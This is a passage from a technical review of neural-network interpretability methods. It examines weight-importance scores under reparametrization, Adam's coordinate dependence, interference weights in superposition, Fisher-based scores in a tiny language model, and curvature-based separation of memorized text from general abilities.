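Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, derive this rule for any such quadratic form.

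For the ReLU neuron with both weights at 1, both rows of F are (1, 1). For the version with weights 10 and 0.1, the rows are (0.01, 1) and (1, 100). Raising u from 1 to 1.1 in the first version changes the function exactly as raising it from 10 to 11 does in the second. F predicts the same change for both, since ½ × 0.1² × 1 and ½ × 1² × 0.01 both equal 0.005. F also correctly predicts no change in either version when u increases and v decreases by the same small percentage, although the diagonal scores are positive for both weights.

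The rule guarantees the same answer only for a direction that we convert from one version to the other. Directions found separately in each version can differ. The steepest direction, for example, is an equal mixture of u and v in the first version and almost entirely v in the second. Kristiadi and colleagues show that one can fix this by explicitly defining length in parameter space and transforming that definition along with everything else, but someone still has to choose the definition.

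Parameter components can also remain valid when the weights are rewritten. A rank-one piece of W_Q, written abᵀ, becomes (Ga)bᵀ, which still has rank one, and removing it has the same effect as before. A parameter decomposition of one version therefore gives a valid decomposition of every other version inside the head. It is less certain that a new search on the rewritten weights would find that decomposition, because two runs of VPD on the same weights agreed so little.

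An ablation's score stays the same across equivalent versions of a network if the ablation removes something that exists in every version, such as the whole output of a head or neuron. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can change the ranking of neurons by activation variance to any order. Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights gives a ranking that rescaling doesn't change.

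Gradient scores can work for whole heads too. In the rotated example, weight times gradient for the two entries of q went from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, but the sum stayed at 1. In general, no invertible G changes the sum of weight times gradient over all of W_Q, provided that one adds before squaring or taking absolute values. Kim gives a more elaborate score with the same property for any product of two full-rank matrices, and notes that it assigns no importance to individual coordinates. In general, a score that depends only on what the head computes can't also rank the separate weights inside it.

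### Rescaled transformers

Kim measured how rescaling affects importance rankings in trained models. The main tests covered 66 cases, each pairing one layer of a text classifier with one of the two kinds of rescaling inside its heads. Kim rescaled the heads by different factors, checked that the classifier still predicted the same labels, and ranked the heads by the size of their gradients before and after. In the median case, only one head was in the top three both times, which is typical of two random choices of three heads out of twelve. Ablating whole heads gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 cases.

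In the most extreme pruning test, Kim used gradient size to choose 22 heads to remove from ELECTRA, a sentiment classifier with 95.18% accuracy before pruning. The lists from the original and rescaled versions differed in four heads. Removing the heads on one list left accuracy at 94.84%, while removing those on the other reduced it to 50.92%, close to guessing.

The bad list came from the original weights. Rescaling happened to improve the choice, so the result doesn't show that a model's own coordinates are better. It does show that agreement between versions is not enough. Kim found that balancing the sizes of the paired matrices beforehand led to the same choice of heads in both versions, but warns that this choice can still damage the model.

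These tests are limited as evidence about importance scores in general, for two reasons. First, Kim ranked heads by raw gradient size, while established pruning scores multiply the gradient by the weight, which cancels the rescaling. Second, the main tests used large rescalings that raised the average gradient size by a factor of 2.0 to 3.5, while eight public models that Kim examined were already nearly balanced and needed factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Milder rescaling had less effect on average. In one classifier, the overlap between the top-three lists was 0.79, compared with 0.51 for aggressive rescaling. But milder rescaling still produced an accuracy gap of 18 percentage points in one pruning test, though the gap stayed below one point in another.

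Larger changes also occur in practice. Kim points out that common compression methods rescale or rotate a model's internal representations to make the model easier to shrink. An importance score computed after such a step depends on coordinates chosen for compression rather than for measuring importance.

### Coordinates that training might favour

A defender of single-weight scores can reply that people score the network that training produced, not a randomly rewritten one. If that network's coordinates line up with its mechanisms, the existence of other versions that compute the same function doesn't undermine the scores.

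This reply is fairly good for changes of scale. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent on the ReLU neuron never changes u² − v², so weights that start small stay nearly equal in size. Weight decay also favours equal sizes. Kim's eight models are nearly balanced, which fits this.

Rotation is different. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) discusses a network that multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices in turn. The network has four independent continuous symmetries, but gradient descent conserves only three independent quantities, and the symmetry left over is rotation. If the weights start near zero, the three conserved quantities fix everything about the balance between the two matrices except a shared rotation. Gradient descent isn't biased toward any particular rotation, so the random starting weights determine it.

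In an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's neurons into one another changes the function. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to compress language models, accordingly finds that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden layer. This supports treating neurons as real units.

It gives much less support for treating single weights as units, because the activation function fixes the basis at only one end of each weight. The simplified "John" neuron had input weights of 1.4 and 0.2, and the 0.2 mixed contributions from two contexts. Rotating the residual stream by eight degrees, along with every matrix that touches it, would change those weights to 1.41 and 0 without changing the neuron's response to any input. Normalization layers complicate this rotation in real models, but with the most common kind in recent language models, the rotation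 still works if one first moves the layer's own scale factors into the next matrix.

Inside attention heads and in the residual stream, only the optimizer can treat some coordinates differently from others. Adam does so because it scales each weight's step separately. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount. If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again moves both coordinates equally, but in the original coordinates this step changes only the first weight.

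Several experiments confirm that Adam's performance depends on the choice of coordinates. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that random rotations of the parameter space make Adam worse at training transformers, although some structured rotations do no harm or even help. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 did significantly worse when Adam trained it in rotated coordinates. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, showed that even a small rotation of the training data can turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent into a disadvantage.

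These results show that Adam exploits some structure in the usual coordinates, but they don't show that this structure is inside attention heads. A random rotation of all the parameters mixes weights from different neurons and layers, so it destroys far more than the arrangement within a head.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested attention heads directly by training pairs of small transformers on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 47). Both models in a pair started with the same function and saw the same data, but one had randomly rotated queries and keys. With SGD, the two models differed no more than two copies separated by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. With Adam, they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the slightly perturbed copies. By the end of training, their W_QᵀW_K products differed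 by 56%.

So the coordinates inside a head influence what Adam learns, but that doesn't show that the head's mechanisms align with them. Researchers usually draw the starting weights from a distribution that rotation doesn't change, so a rotated start is just another random start, and no rotation of a head can be better for Adam on average. Adam could still align a head's mechanisms with its coordinates during training, but Singh's experiment doesn't measure whether it does.

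The reply also depends on the optimizer. Singh shows that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, treats all rotations of a head alike, so heads trained with it have no favoured coordinates. The architecture also affects which rotations leave the function unchanged. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which turn pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* explains that queries and keys in these models can be rotated freely only within each pair, which gives 32 separate rotations for a head of width 64. Values and outputs can still be rotated freely, except that heads that share values must share a rotation.

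### Scoring a rotated network

Kim rescaled attention heads but didn't rotate them, and rotation is the change that alters weight-times-gradient scores. The missing experiment is to take a transformer trained with Adam, apply a random rotation to each head's value and output matrices, confirm that the predictions stay the same, and recompute the importance scores for one skill, repeating this with many different rotations. Scoring the original model several times on fresh data would show how much the ranking changes from sampling alone.

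It is more useful to measure how many of the top-scoring weights one must delete to destroy the skill, and how much the deletions harm other skills, than to compare the rankings weight by weight, which would mostly confirm the arithmetic of the 45-degree example. If Adam aligns mechanisms with coordinates, the original version should need fewer deletions than nearly all the rotated ones, or its deletions should do less harm to other skills. This advantage should also disappear in an otherwise similar model trained with SGD or Muon. If the original instead falls near the middle of the rotated versions, the ranking of weights within a head is an accident of initialization, and only scores for whole heads, or for directions that one can carry from version to version, would be worth reporting.

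## Does a high score mean that a weight serves a circuit?

A weight can have a large effect on a network's output and still serve no purpose. Superposition makes this likely, because training can't adjust connections independently when they share the same few dimensions. Such weights are called interference weights. Researchers have mostly studied them among virtual weights, which are the direct connections found by multiplying out a network's matrices. Rotating the residual stream leaves virtual weights unchanged, so their scores avoid one problem with scoring raw weights.

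### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues began by reinterpreting the toy model of superposition as a very simple circuit that copies each feature from input to output. Each feature should therefore have one real connection, to its own output. Their first version has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. It therefore has 100 real connections among 10,000 virtual weights.

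Interference can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between a virtual weight's actual value and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the network had room for every feature. Under the second, the whole weight counts as interference if ablating it doesn't raise the loss.

The two definitions give different results for the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. Its virtual weights are 1.45 from each feature to its own output, 0.45 between neighbours, and −1.17 between non-neighbours. With five dimensions, the network could copy every feature with a weight of 1 and have no other connections. Even the useful weight of 1.45 therefore contains 0.45 of interference under the first definition, but all of it is real under the second, because the feature's output would vanish without it.

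The weight of −1.17 is interference by both definitions. Deleting it changes nothing when only one of the two features is active and restores a correct output when both are active and would otherwise cancel. Yet the weight is almost as large in magnitude as the useful one.

The definitions differ even more when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value x and share one dimension. All four virtual weights can then be 0.5, and each output is 0.5x + 0.5x = x, which is correct. The two cross-connections have an ideal value of zero, but deleting either one would halve an output. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can reinforce the signal in this way when features are strongly correlated. The second definition is more useful for finding circuits because it counts such connections as part of the computation.

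### Connections that return with another seed

Olah and colleagues also trained a second toy model from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight against its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree.

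This comparison does not require matching neurons between runs, because the data define the features. The connection from feature 7 to output 12 therefore means the same thing in both models. In the pentagon, a feature's weight to its own output is 1.45 in every run. But features that are neighbours in one run may lie far apart in the next, which changes the weight between them from 0.45 to −1.17.

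Two runs can agree on a weight that is only interference. Each feature in the pentagon has two neighbours among the other four, so if all arrangements are equally likely, two runs will agree on a given interference weight half the time. Larger models allow more arrangements, but Olah and colleagues found settings in which two runs always reached the same one. They also found settings in which runs reached one of two very different solutions, so a weight that appears in only one run may still be useful there.

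The test also requires training a second model. If both language models use the same vocabulary, their tokens and outputs match automatically, but researchers have to match internal features by their behavior.

### Cheap ways to find real weights

If real weights were always larger than interference weights, a size threshold would separate them. To study a harder case, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a random set of connections instead of copying its inputs. The network represents 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features form eight blocks of 16, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block are real. Roughly 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights therefore correspond to real connections, and the real and interference weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues found no setting that preserved all the properties they wanted, including this overlap, until training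 converged.

They treated a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then tested four cheaper ways of finding such weights:

- the size of the virtual weight;
- expected attribution, which multiplies the weight by the average activation of its source, counting only inputs on which its target is active;
- target-weighted attribution, which gives more influence to inputs on which the target is strongly active;
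- frequency, or how often the source and target are active together.

The second of these would give a weight of 2 a score of 0.002 if its source and target were active together on one input in a thousand, with the source at strength 1. At the same source strength, a weight of 0.5 whose features were active together on one input in ten would score 0.05. This can remove large connections between features that are never active together, but it can also miss inhibition, because a strong negative weight may prevent its target from ever being active at the same time as its source.

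Olah and colleagues plotted precision, the share of selected weights that are real, against recall, the share of real weights selected. They then replaced recall with the total effect of the selected weights on the loss, since missing an important connection is worse than missing a trivial one. The heuristics looked much more promising on this measure. But the total adds up the effects of ablating weights separately, so it doesn't show how well a network would work with only the selected weights.

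Arora and colleagues ran that test on their own version of the model, changing it only by freezing the matrix that squeezes the features together. Freezing it reliably reproduced the original patterns. Learned masks and Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over randomly chosen points between the intact and ablated states, far outperformed the four heuristics. Both came close to the ranking given by single ablations. When they kept only the weights ranked highest by one version of the learned mask and deleted the rest, the pruned model had a lower loss than the full model. That mask had ranked even the interference weights by how much they helped or harmed the model.

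The comparison is somewhat uneven because the learned masks and Expected Gradients use the loss, while the four heuristics use only weights and activations. It still shows that some large connections in the toy model were harmful, and that a method using the loss can find them.

### A language model written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues looked for the same effect in a transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalization layers, so multiplying its matrices gives exact connections. Because the MLP neurons respond to mixtures of things, they replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's errors back separately and didn't score them.

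The inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are scores, or logits, for the same 4,096 tokens. The model's 2.9 million parameters give about 331 million virtual weights, in six families:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to output | 21.0 million |
| Input directly to transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to output | 16.8 million |
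| Input to output through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to transcoder feature through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, controlling where the four heads attend | 104.9 million |

Turner and colleagues gave these weights two scores. Fisher effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a lists the amount that the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, and its variance is zero. The score approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that feeds a single logit directly, it becomes

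½w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the predicted probability of the target token. This is the saliency of Le Cun and colleagues, computed with Fisher information. Turner and colleagues averaged it over about 537 million tokens.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. It is positive if the weight improves predictions on average and negative if the weight makes them worse. Helpfulness takes far more work to estimate because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so for most kinds of connection, Turner and colleagues measured it only for samples of weights.

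### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position adds most to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because all three paths raise it fairly high.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the loss worse. Turner and colleagues attribute its size to superposition, since training the virtual weights directly would not make it large. They know of no earlier work that identified such a weight in a trained transformer by its effect on the loss.

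The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low. For example, if the weight is 2 for "utions" and 1 for "E", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.2, then w²p(1 − p) is 0.0004 for "utions" and 0.16 for "E". Ranking the real weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top-ranked tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters.

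Size is sometimes a good guide. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text are very helpful, and they raise the probability of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature for word endings in French and other European languages lead to Arabic script, which is interference. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down, but it still leaves other harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

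Another feature is active mainly on newlines in blocks of code, although its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant contribution. The most effective direct weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from responding to those tokens. Attention provides the information that the text is code. A researcher who looked only for large positive weights would have misunderstood how the feature works.

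### Helpful at the top, mixed in the middle

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to include many from both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

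This is good evidence that a very high score means a virtual weight does something useful. But there is no obvious cutoff. Among the direct connections from "IN", effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between the useful connections and the useless ones.

Low scores were more useful for deciding what to delete. The loss below is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and the full model's test loss is 3.38:

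| Virtual weights removed, least effective first | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing weights by size did much more damage overall. But with 85% of its virtual weights removed, the model still has about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original. Keeping only 1%, which would bring the count close to the original's, badly damaged the model's predictions.

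Turner and colleagues also randomly sampled 7,765 weights to estimate how many are helpful. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% with a negative mean. The negative share was still tens of percent when counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Nearly half of the weights were helpful, but they don't necessarily all belong to circuits. If superposition created connections at random, some would improve predictions by chance, and the sampled values were roughly symmetric around zero. However, the helpful values added up to about 13 times the harmful ones, and most of the helpful total came from a few weights. Keeping the most helpful 2.43% of weights would preserve 90% of that total, while preserving 99% would take 13.6%.

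Training the same transformer from several seeds could help separate connections that help by chance from learned ones. The 21 million direct connections from inputs to outputs can be compared across runs without any matching, because the vocabulary and positions stay the same. A weight that was slightly helpful in several runs would be a better candidate for part of a circuit than one that was helpful in only one. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer runs would show whether some of the harmful weights disappear.

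### The missing sign

Effectiveness measures only how far a weight moves the model's predictions, so a harmful weight can score as high as a helpful one. Suppose a source is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens and has a weight of 1 to a token that the model gives a 10% probability in those contexts. The effectiveness of this weight is ½ × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00045 nats, however often the token actually comes next. Deleting the weight raises the average loss by 0.00035 nats if the token comes next 10% of the time in those contexts, but lowers it by 0.00065 nats if the token never does.

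The formula behind Optimal Brain Damage shows what is missing. Deleting a weight w changes the loss by approximately

−gw + ½hw²

where g is the gradient and h the curvature. For a virtual weight that feeds a logit directly, the second term is exactly the Fisher effectiveness, which is never negative. Any sign has to come from the first term. Le Cun and colleagues could drop that term for trained parameters, but training doesn't bring it close to zero for virtual weights, because it can't adjust them one at a time.

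In the example, g is 0.01 × (0.1 − q), where q is how often the token comes next. If q is 0.1, the first term is zero and the weight is helpful. If q is zero, the first term is −0.001, which outweighs the second term's 0.00045, so the weight is harmful. A saliency formula designed for parameters therefore leaves out the term that identifies harmful virtual weights. This probably explains part of the advantage of the two methods that Arora and colleagues tested, since both use the gradient of the loss.

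More generally, Fisher information has no sign because it averages over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions, without comparing those predictions with the data. A weight is harmful if deleting it lowers the average loss, which is possible only if the model's probabilities are wrong in some context. Finding harmful weights therefore requires the correct answers.

Helpfulness depends on the text used to measure it, so a connection that is harmless on ordinary text could matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. They think researchers studying a model's alignment may be able to ignore interference, but they aren't fully convinced.

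### Virtual weights are not parameters

These results don't show that a high Fisher score on a raw parameter means the parameter serves a circuit. Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights, and deleting a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original model's parameters.

A small example shows why. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the token "IN" writes (1, 2) to it. Three outputs read from the stream along different directions:

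| Output | Reads along | Original | First parameter deleted | Second parameter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E" | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "T" | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "utions" | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting either of the token's parameters reduces the unwanted weight on "utions" from 4 to 2, but it also weakens "E". Changing both parameters can set "utions" to 0 while keeping "E" at 3, but only with the values (−3, 6), which raise "T" from 2 to 6. One could instead change the direction along which "utions" reads, but this would alter the connections between "utions" and every other token.

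Each parameter therefore contributes to both useful and harmful connections. Its score could be high because of "E", "utions", or both. In the real model, each number in a token's embedding affects the token's direct connections to all 4,096 outputs, its connections to transcoder features, and its connections through the attention heads.

Decomposing the parameters into directions may not remove the problem. Turner and colleagues point out that the components found by methods such as APD and VPD also have virtual weights between them, because one component writes to the residual stream and another reads from it. They expect these virtual weights to contain similar interference.

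### A better score or a better basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that no importance score will produce a much sparser version of their model. Tens of percent of the weights also seem useful when scored by helpfulness, their most direct measure for a single weight. They also found that Fisher effectiveness gives results similar to the older attribution heuristics. They therefore think that finding a better basis, meaning a different set of units to measure connections between, matters more than refining the score.

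Their sample gives some support for this. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the positive helpfulness values total about 6.1 nats. A perfect ranking that kept 99% of this total would keep 13.6% of the weights and lose about 0.06 nats. Ranking by Fisher effectiveness was nearly as good, losing 0.07 nats while keeping 15% of the weights. The comparison is rough because deletions interact. The 6.1 nats exceed the 4.94 nats by which the whole model improves on random guessing.

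A score with the right sign could still be useful. The same scaling gives a total of about 0.5 nats for the harmful weights, so removing them might improve the model's predictions, as it did in the toy model. But removing them wouldn't reduce the number of helpful connections left to interpret.

A change of basis could reduce that number. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model might treat tokens as members of groups, such as languages or parts of speech. Suppose any of 100 tokens that end a word can precede any of 100 tokens that start one. Encoding this rule token by token takes 10,000 weights, and no score should discard any of them because they are all helpful. With one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "a word may start", the rule takes only 201 weights: 100 into the first unit, one between the units, and 100 out of the second.

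*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of a trained model as products of sparse matrices to find new units. The intermediate units of these products can then be scored and pruned without training a separate replacement network. The transformers of Gao and colleagues don't need this conversion because their weights are sparse from the start.

Turner and colleagues propose using effectiveness and helpfulness to recognize a better basis. In such a basis, researchers could discard the vast majority of connections as ineffective or harmful and still have a model that predicts well. A fair comparison would also have to count the weights that define the new units. Otherwise, a basis could look sparse only because its units were complicated, for instance if it had one unit for each common sentence. The rule about word endings passes this stricter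 test because its total of 201 already includes the weights that assign tokens to groups.

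## Can curvature sort weights by function?

The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it contains information about which weights act together, unlike a single score per weight. K-FAC, the most common approximation of that matrix, also gives each layer a new basis without training a second network. Researchers have used this basis to separate memorized text from more general abilities. Curvature has done much worse at the harder task of sorting those general abilities into individual mechanisms.

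### From pairs of weights to directions

Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations a by a matrix W, and g holds the rates at which the log-probability of the model's answer changes with the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is then gᵢaⱼ, so the Fisher entry for the pair Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ]. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces this with

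E[gᵢgₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ]

The first averages form a matrix G and the second a matrix A. Their Kronecker product, G ⊗ A, approximates the Fisher matrix and contains every entry of G multiplied by every entry of A. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the exact Fisher matrix has a trillion entries, while G and A have two million in total.

This saving depends on two assumptions. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and it treats activations and gradients as independent, though *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that they are not independent in practice. Under the second assumption, the weights in a circuit can score the same as weights outside it. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. On half the examples, only the first input is active and only the first output matters. On the other half, only the second input is active and only the second output matters. The exact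 Fisher scores are ½ for the two weights that connect matching inputs and outputs, and zero for the two that cross over. K-FAC assigns ¼ to all four, because it uses how often each input is active and how often each output matters, but not how often the two coincide. EK-FAC, a refinement, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, which largely corrects such errors.

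Those directions come from the eigenvectors of G and A. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then the rank-one matrix uvᵀ is a direction in parameter space with curvature λμ. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses this fact to find directions in which new training should do little harm. Like a subcomponent in parameter decomposition, uvᵀ reads one direction and writes another. It usually involves every weight in the matrix, so K-FAC ranks directions rather than single weights.

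Suppose, for example, that the network y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has weights 3 and 1, and that 90% of its inputs are feature A, (1, 1), and 10% are feature B, (1, −1). The two weights still have equal diagonal scores, but the matrix A has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. These are exactly the two mechanisms, so removing the low-curvature one removes only the response to B.

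The example works only because the features are perpendicular and one is more common than the other. Superposition causes a more basic problem, because the eigenvectors of A are perpendicular and there are only as many of them as the layer has inputs. A layer that reads the pentagon's five features from two dimensions has only two eigenvectors, so at least three features can't have their own.

### Shared structure and memorized text

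Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of this basis in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used about 20 million tokens to compute G and A for the MLP layers of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They also collected passages that the models had memorized, meaning that a model given 64 tokens of the passage reproduces the next 48 exactly.

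Memorized text activated low-curvature directions more strongly than ordinary text did. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, activations were 23.1% stronger on memorized text along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature, and 26% stronger on ordinary text along the top tenth.

This seems to contradict earlier findings that the loss is unusually sharp around memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing curvature on a single example from curvature averaged over the dataset. Suppose all 1,000 examples in a dataset share one direction, which has a curvature of 1 on each. A second direction stores one memorized example and has a curvature of 100 on that example and zero on the rest. The average curvature is then 1 for the shared direction and 0.1 for the memorized one. Average curvature therefore largely reflects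 how many examples use a direction.

They then removed the low-curvature directions from two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total. They compared this edit with two others. One deleted the directions that a matrix amplifies least (those with the smallest singular values). The other, BalancedSubnet, trained a mask over individual weights to make the model forget a set of memorized passages. Perplexity, in the last row, measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

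| | Original | K-FAC | Singular values | Mask on single weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages repeated exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Memorized historical quotations repeated exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

None of the methods had used the quotations to choose what to delete. The mask mostly failed on them, which suggests that it found weights tied to the passages it had trained on, while the K-FAC edit affected memorization more generally. But the singular-value edit did about as well without measuring curvature. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6% survived the singular-value edit. Both edits were also tested on an image classifier that had learned random labels for a tenth of its training images. The classifier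 gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit. The K-FAC edit also raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The K-FAC edit needs no examples of memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues did use such examples to decide which layers to edit.

### What else low curvature removes

The deleted directions also served abilities that people would want to keep. The scores below are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model:

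| Task | Original | K-FAC | Mask on single weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia, with a relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| A second test of facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

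The edit barely affected logical reasoning or performance on questions with the answer in the prompt, but it badly damaged recall and arithmetic. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original had, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rarer facts suffered more. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on some very common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

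Low curvature therefore doesn't mean that a direction has no function. In the two-weight network, too, deleting a direction with little curvature destroyed the response to B. Merullo and colleagues don't know why arithmetic is so vulnerable. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few inputs need. Curvature can't distinguish these explanations, since in both cases the direction matters a great deal on a few examples.

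The ranking also puts recited passages, obscure facts and arithmetic at the same end, so it can't separate them. The mask on single weights did less harm to recall and arithmetic, probably because its training penalized damage to other text. This is evidence for using labeled examples of the function to be removed, whether the units removed are single weights or something else.

### The data behind the curvature

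Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment without K-FAC's approximation. They used ResNet-20, an image classifier small enough to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to its 50,000 training photographs. The network could learn the noise images only by memorizing them.

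In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the directions with the highest curvature gave almost full accuracy on photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so no cutoff separated the two.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a network on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix on only the correctly labeled photographs, the top directions in a layer near the end favored those photographs. The separation was much weaker when they included the wrongly labeled ones, and it disappeared when they ranked directions from all layers together using the full data. The cleanest sorting therefore required knowing in advance which examples were memorized.

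A small linear model helps explain why useful features can end up among the memorized ones. It has d noise features with variance 1, and m training examples beyond those needed to fit the useful features. The data can separate a useful feature from the noise only if the feature's variance exceeds 1 + √(d/m). With 100 noise features and 400 extra examples, the threshold is 1.5. Below that threshold, the measured eigenvectors mix the useful feature with noise, and deleting them removes some of both. A skill the model uses rarely or weakly could be lost in the same way.

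Bernstein and colleagues also computed the Fisher matrix for a single training image and removed the directions with the most curvature for that image. Removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The memorized noise images evidently share directions. When they did the same for one wrongly labeled photograph, the other mislabeled photographs kept 99.8% of their wrong labels. How well curvature isolates a single memory therefore depends on what the network has memorized.

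### Families of features

Curvature can also be used to look for features instead of memories. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed the gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its weights, then took the dot product of the gradients for each pair of inputs. These dot products form a matrix with a row and a column for every input, and each eigenvector of the matrix assigns a number to every input, as a feature would. For a network with one output and a squared-error loss, the matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix, up to a constant factor.

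Lin tested this on a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 29. Such networks represent the numbers as waves of different frequencies. The eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56. The first block matched the waves for the two input numbers almost perfectly, and the second matched the waves for their sum and difference. Each block matched only as a whole, so the blocks separated stages of the calculation but didn't identify the individual frequencies. The first block also matched before training, so it reflected the data and the architecture more than anything the network had learned.

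Lin tested how well the top eigenvectors in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, detect 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun. Lin scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The best eigenvector beat the best principal component of the activations on 13 of the 14 properties. For nouns, the AUC was 0.994 for the eigenvector and 0.964 for the principal component. Lin points out that these results are correlational, since no experiment changed the model along the directions found.

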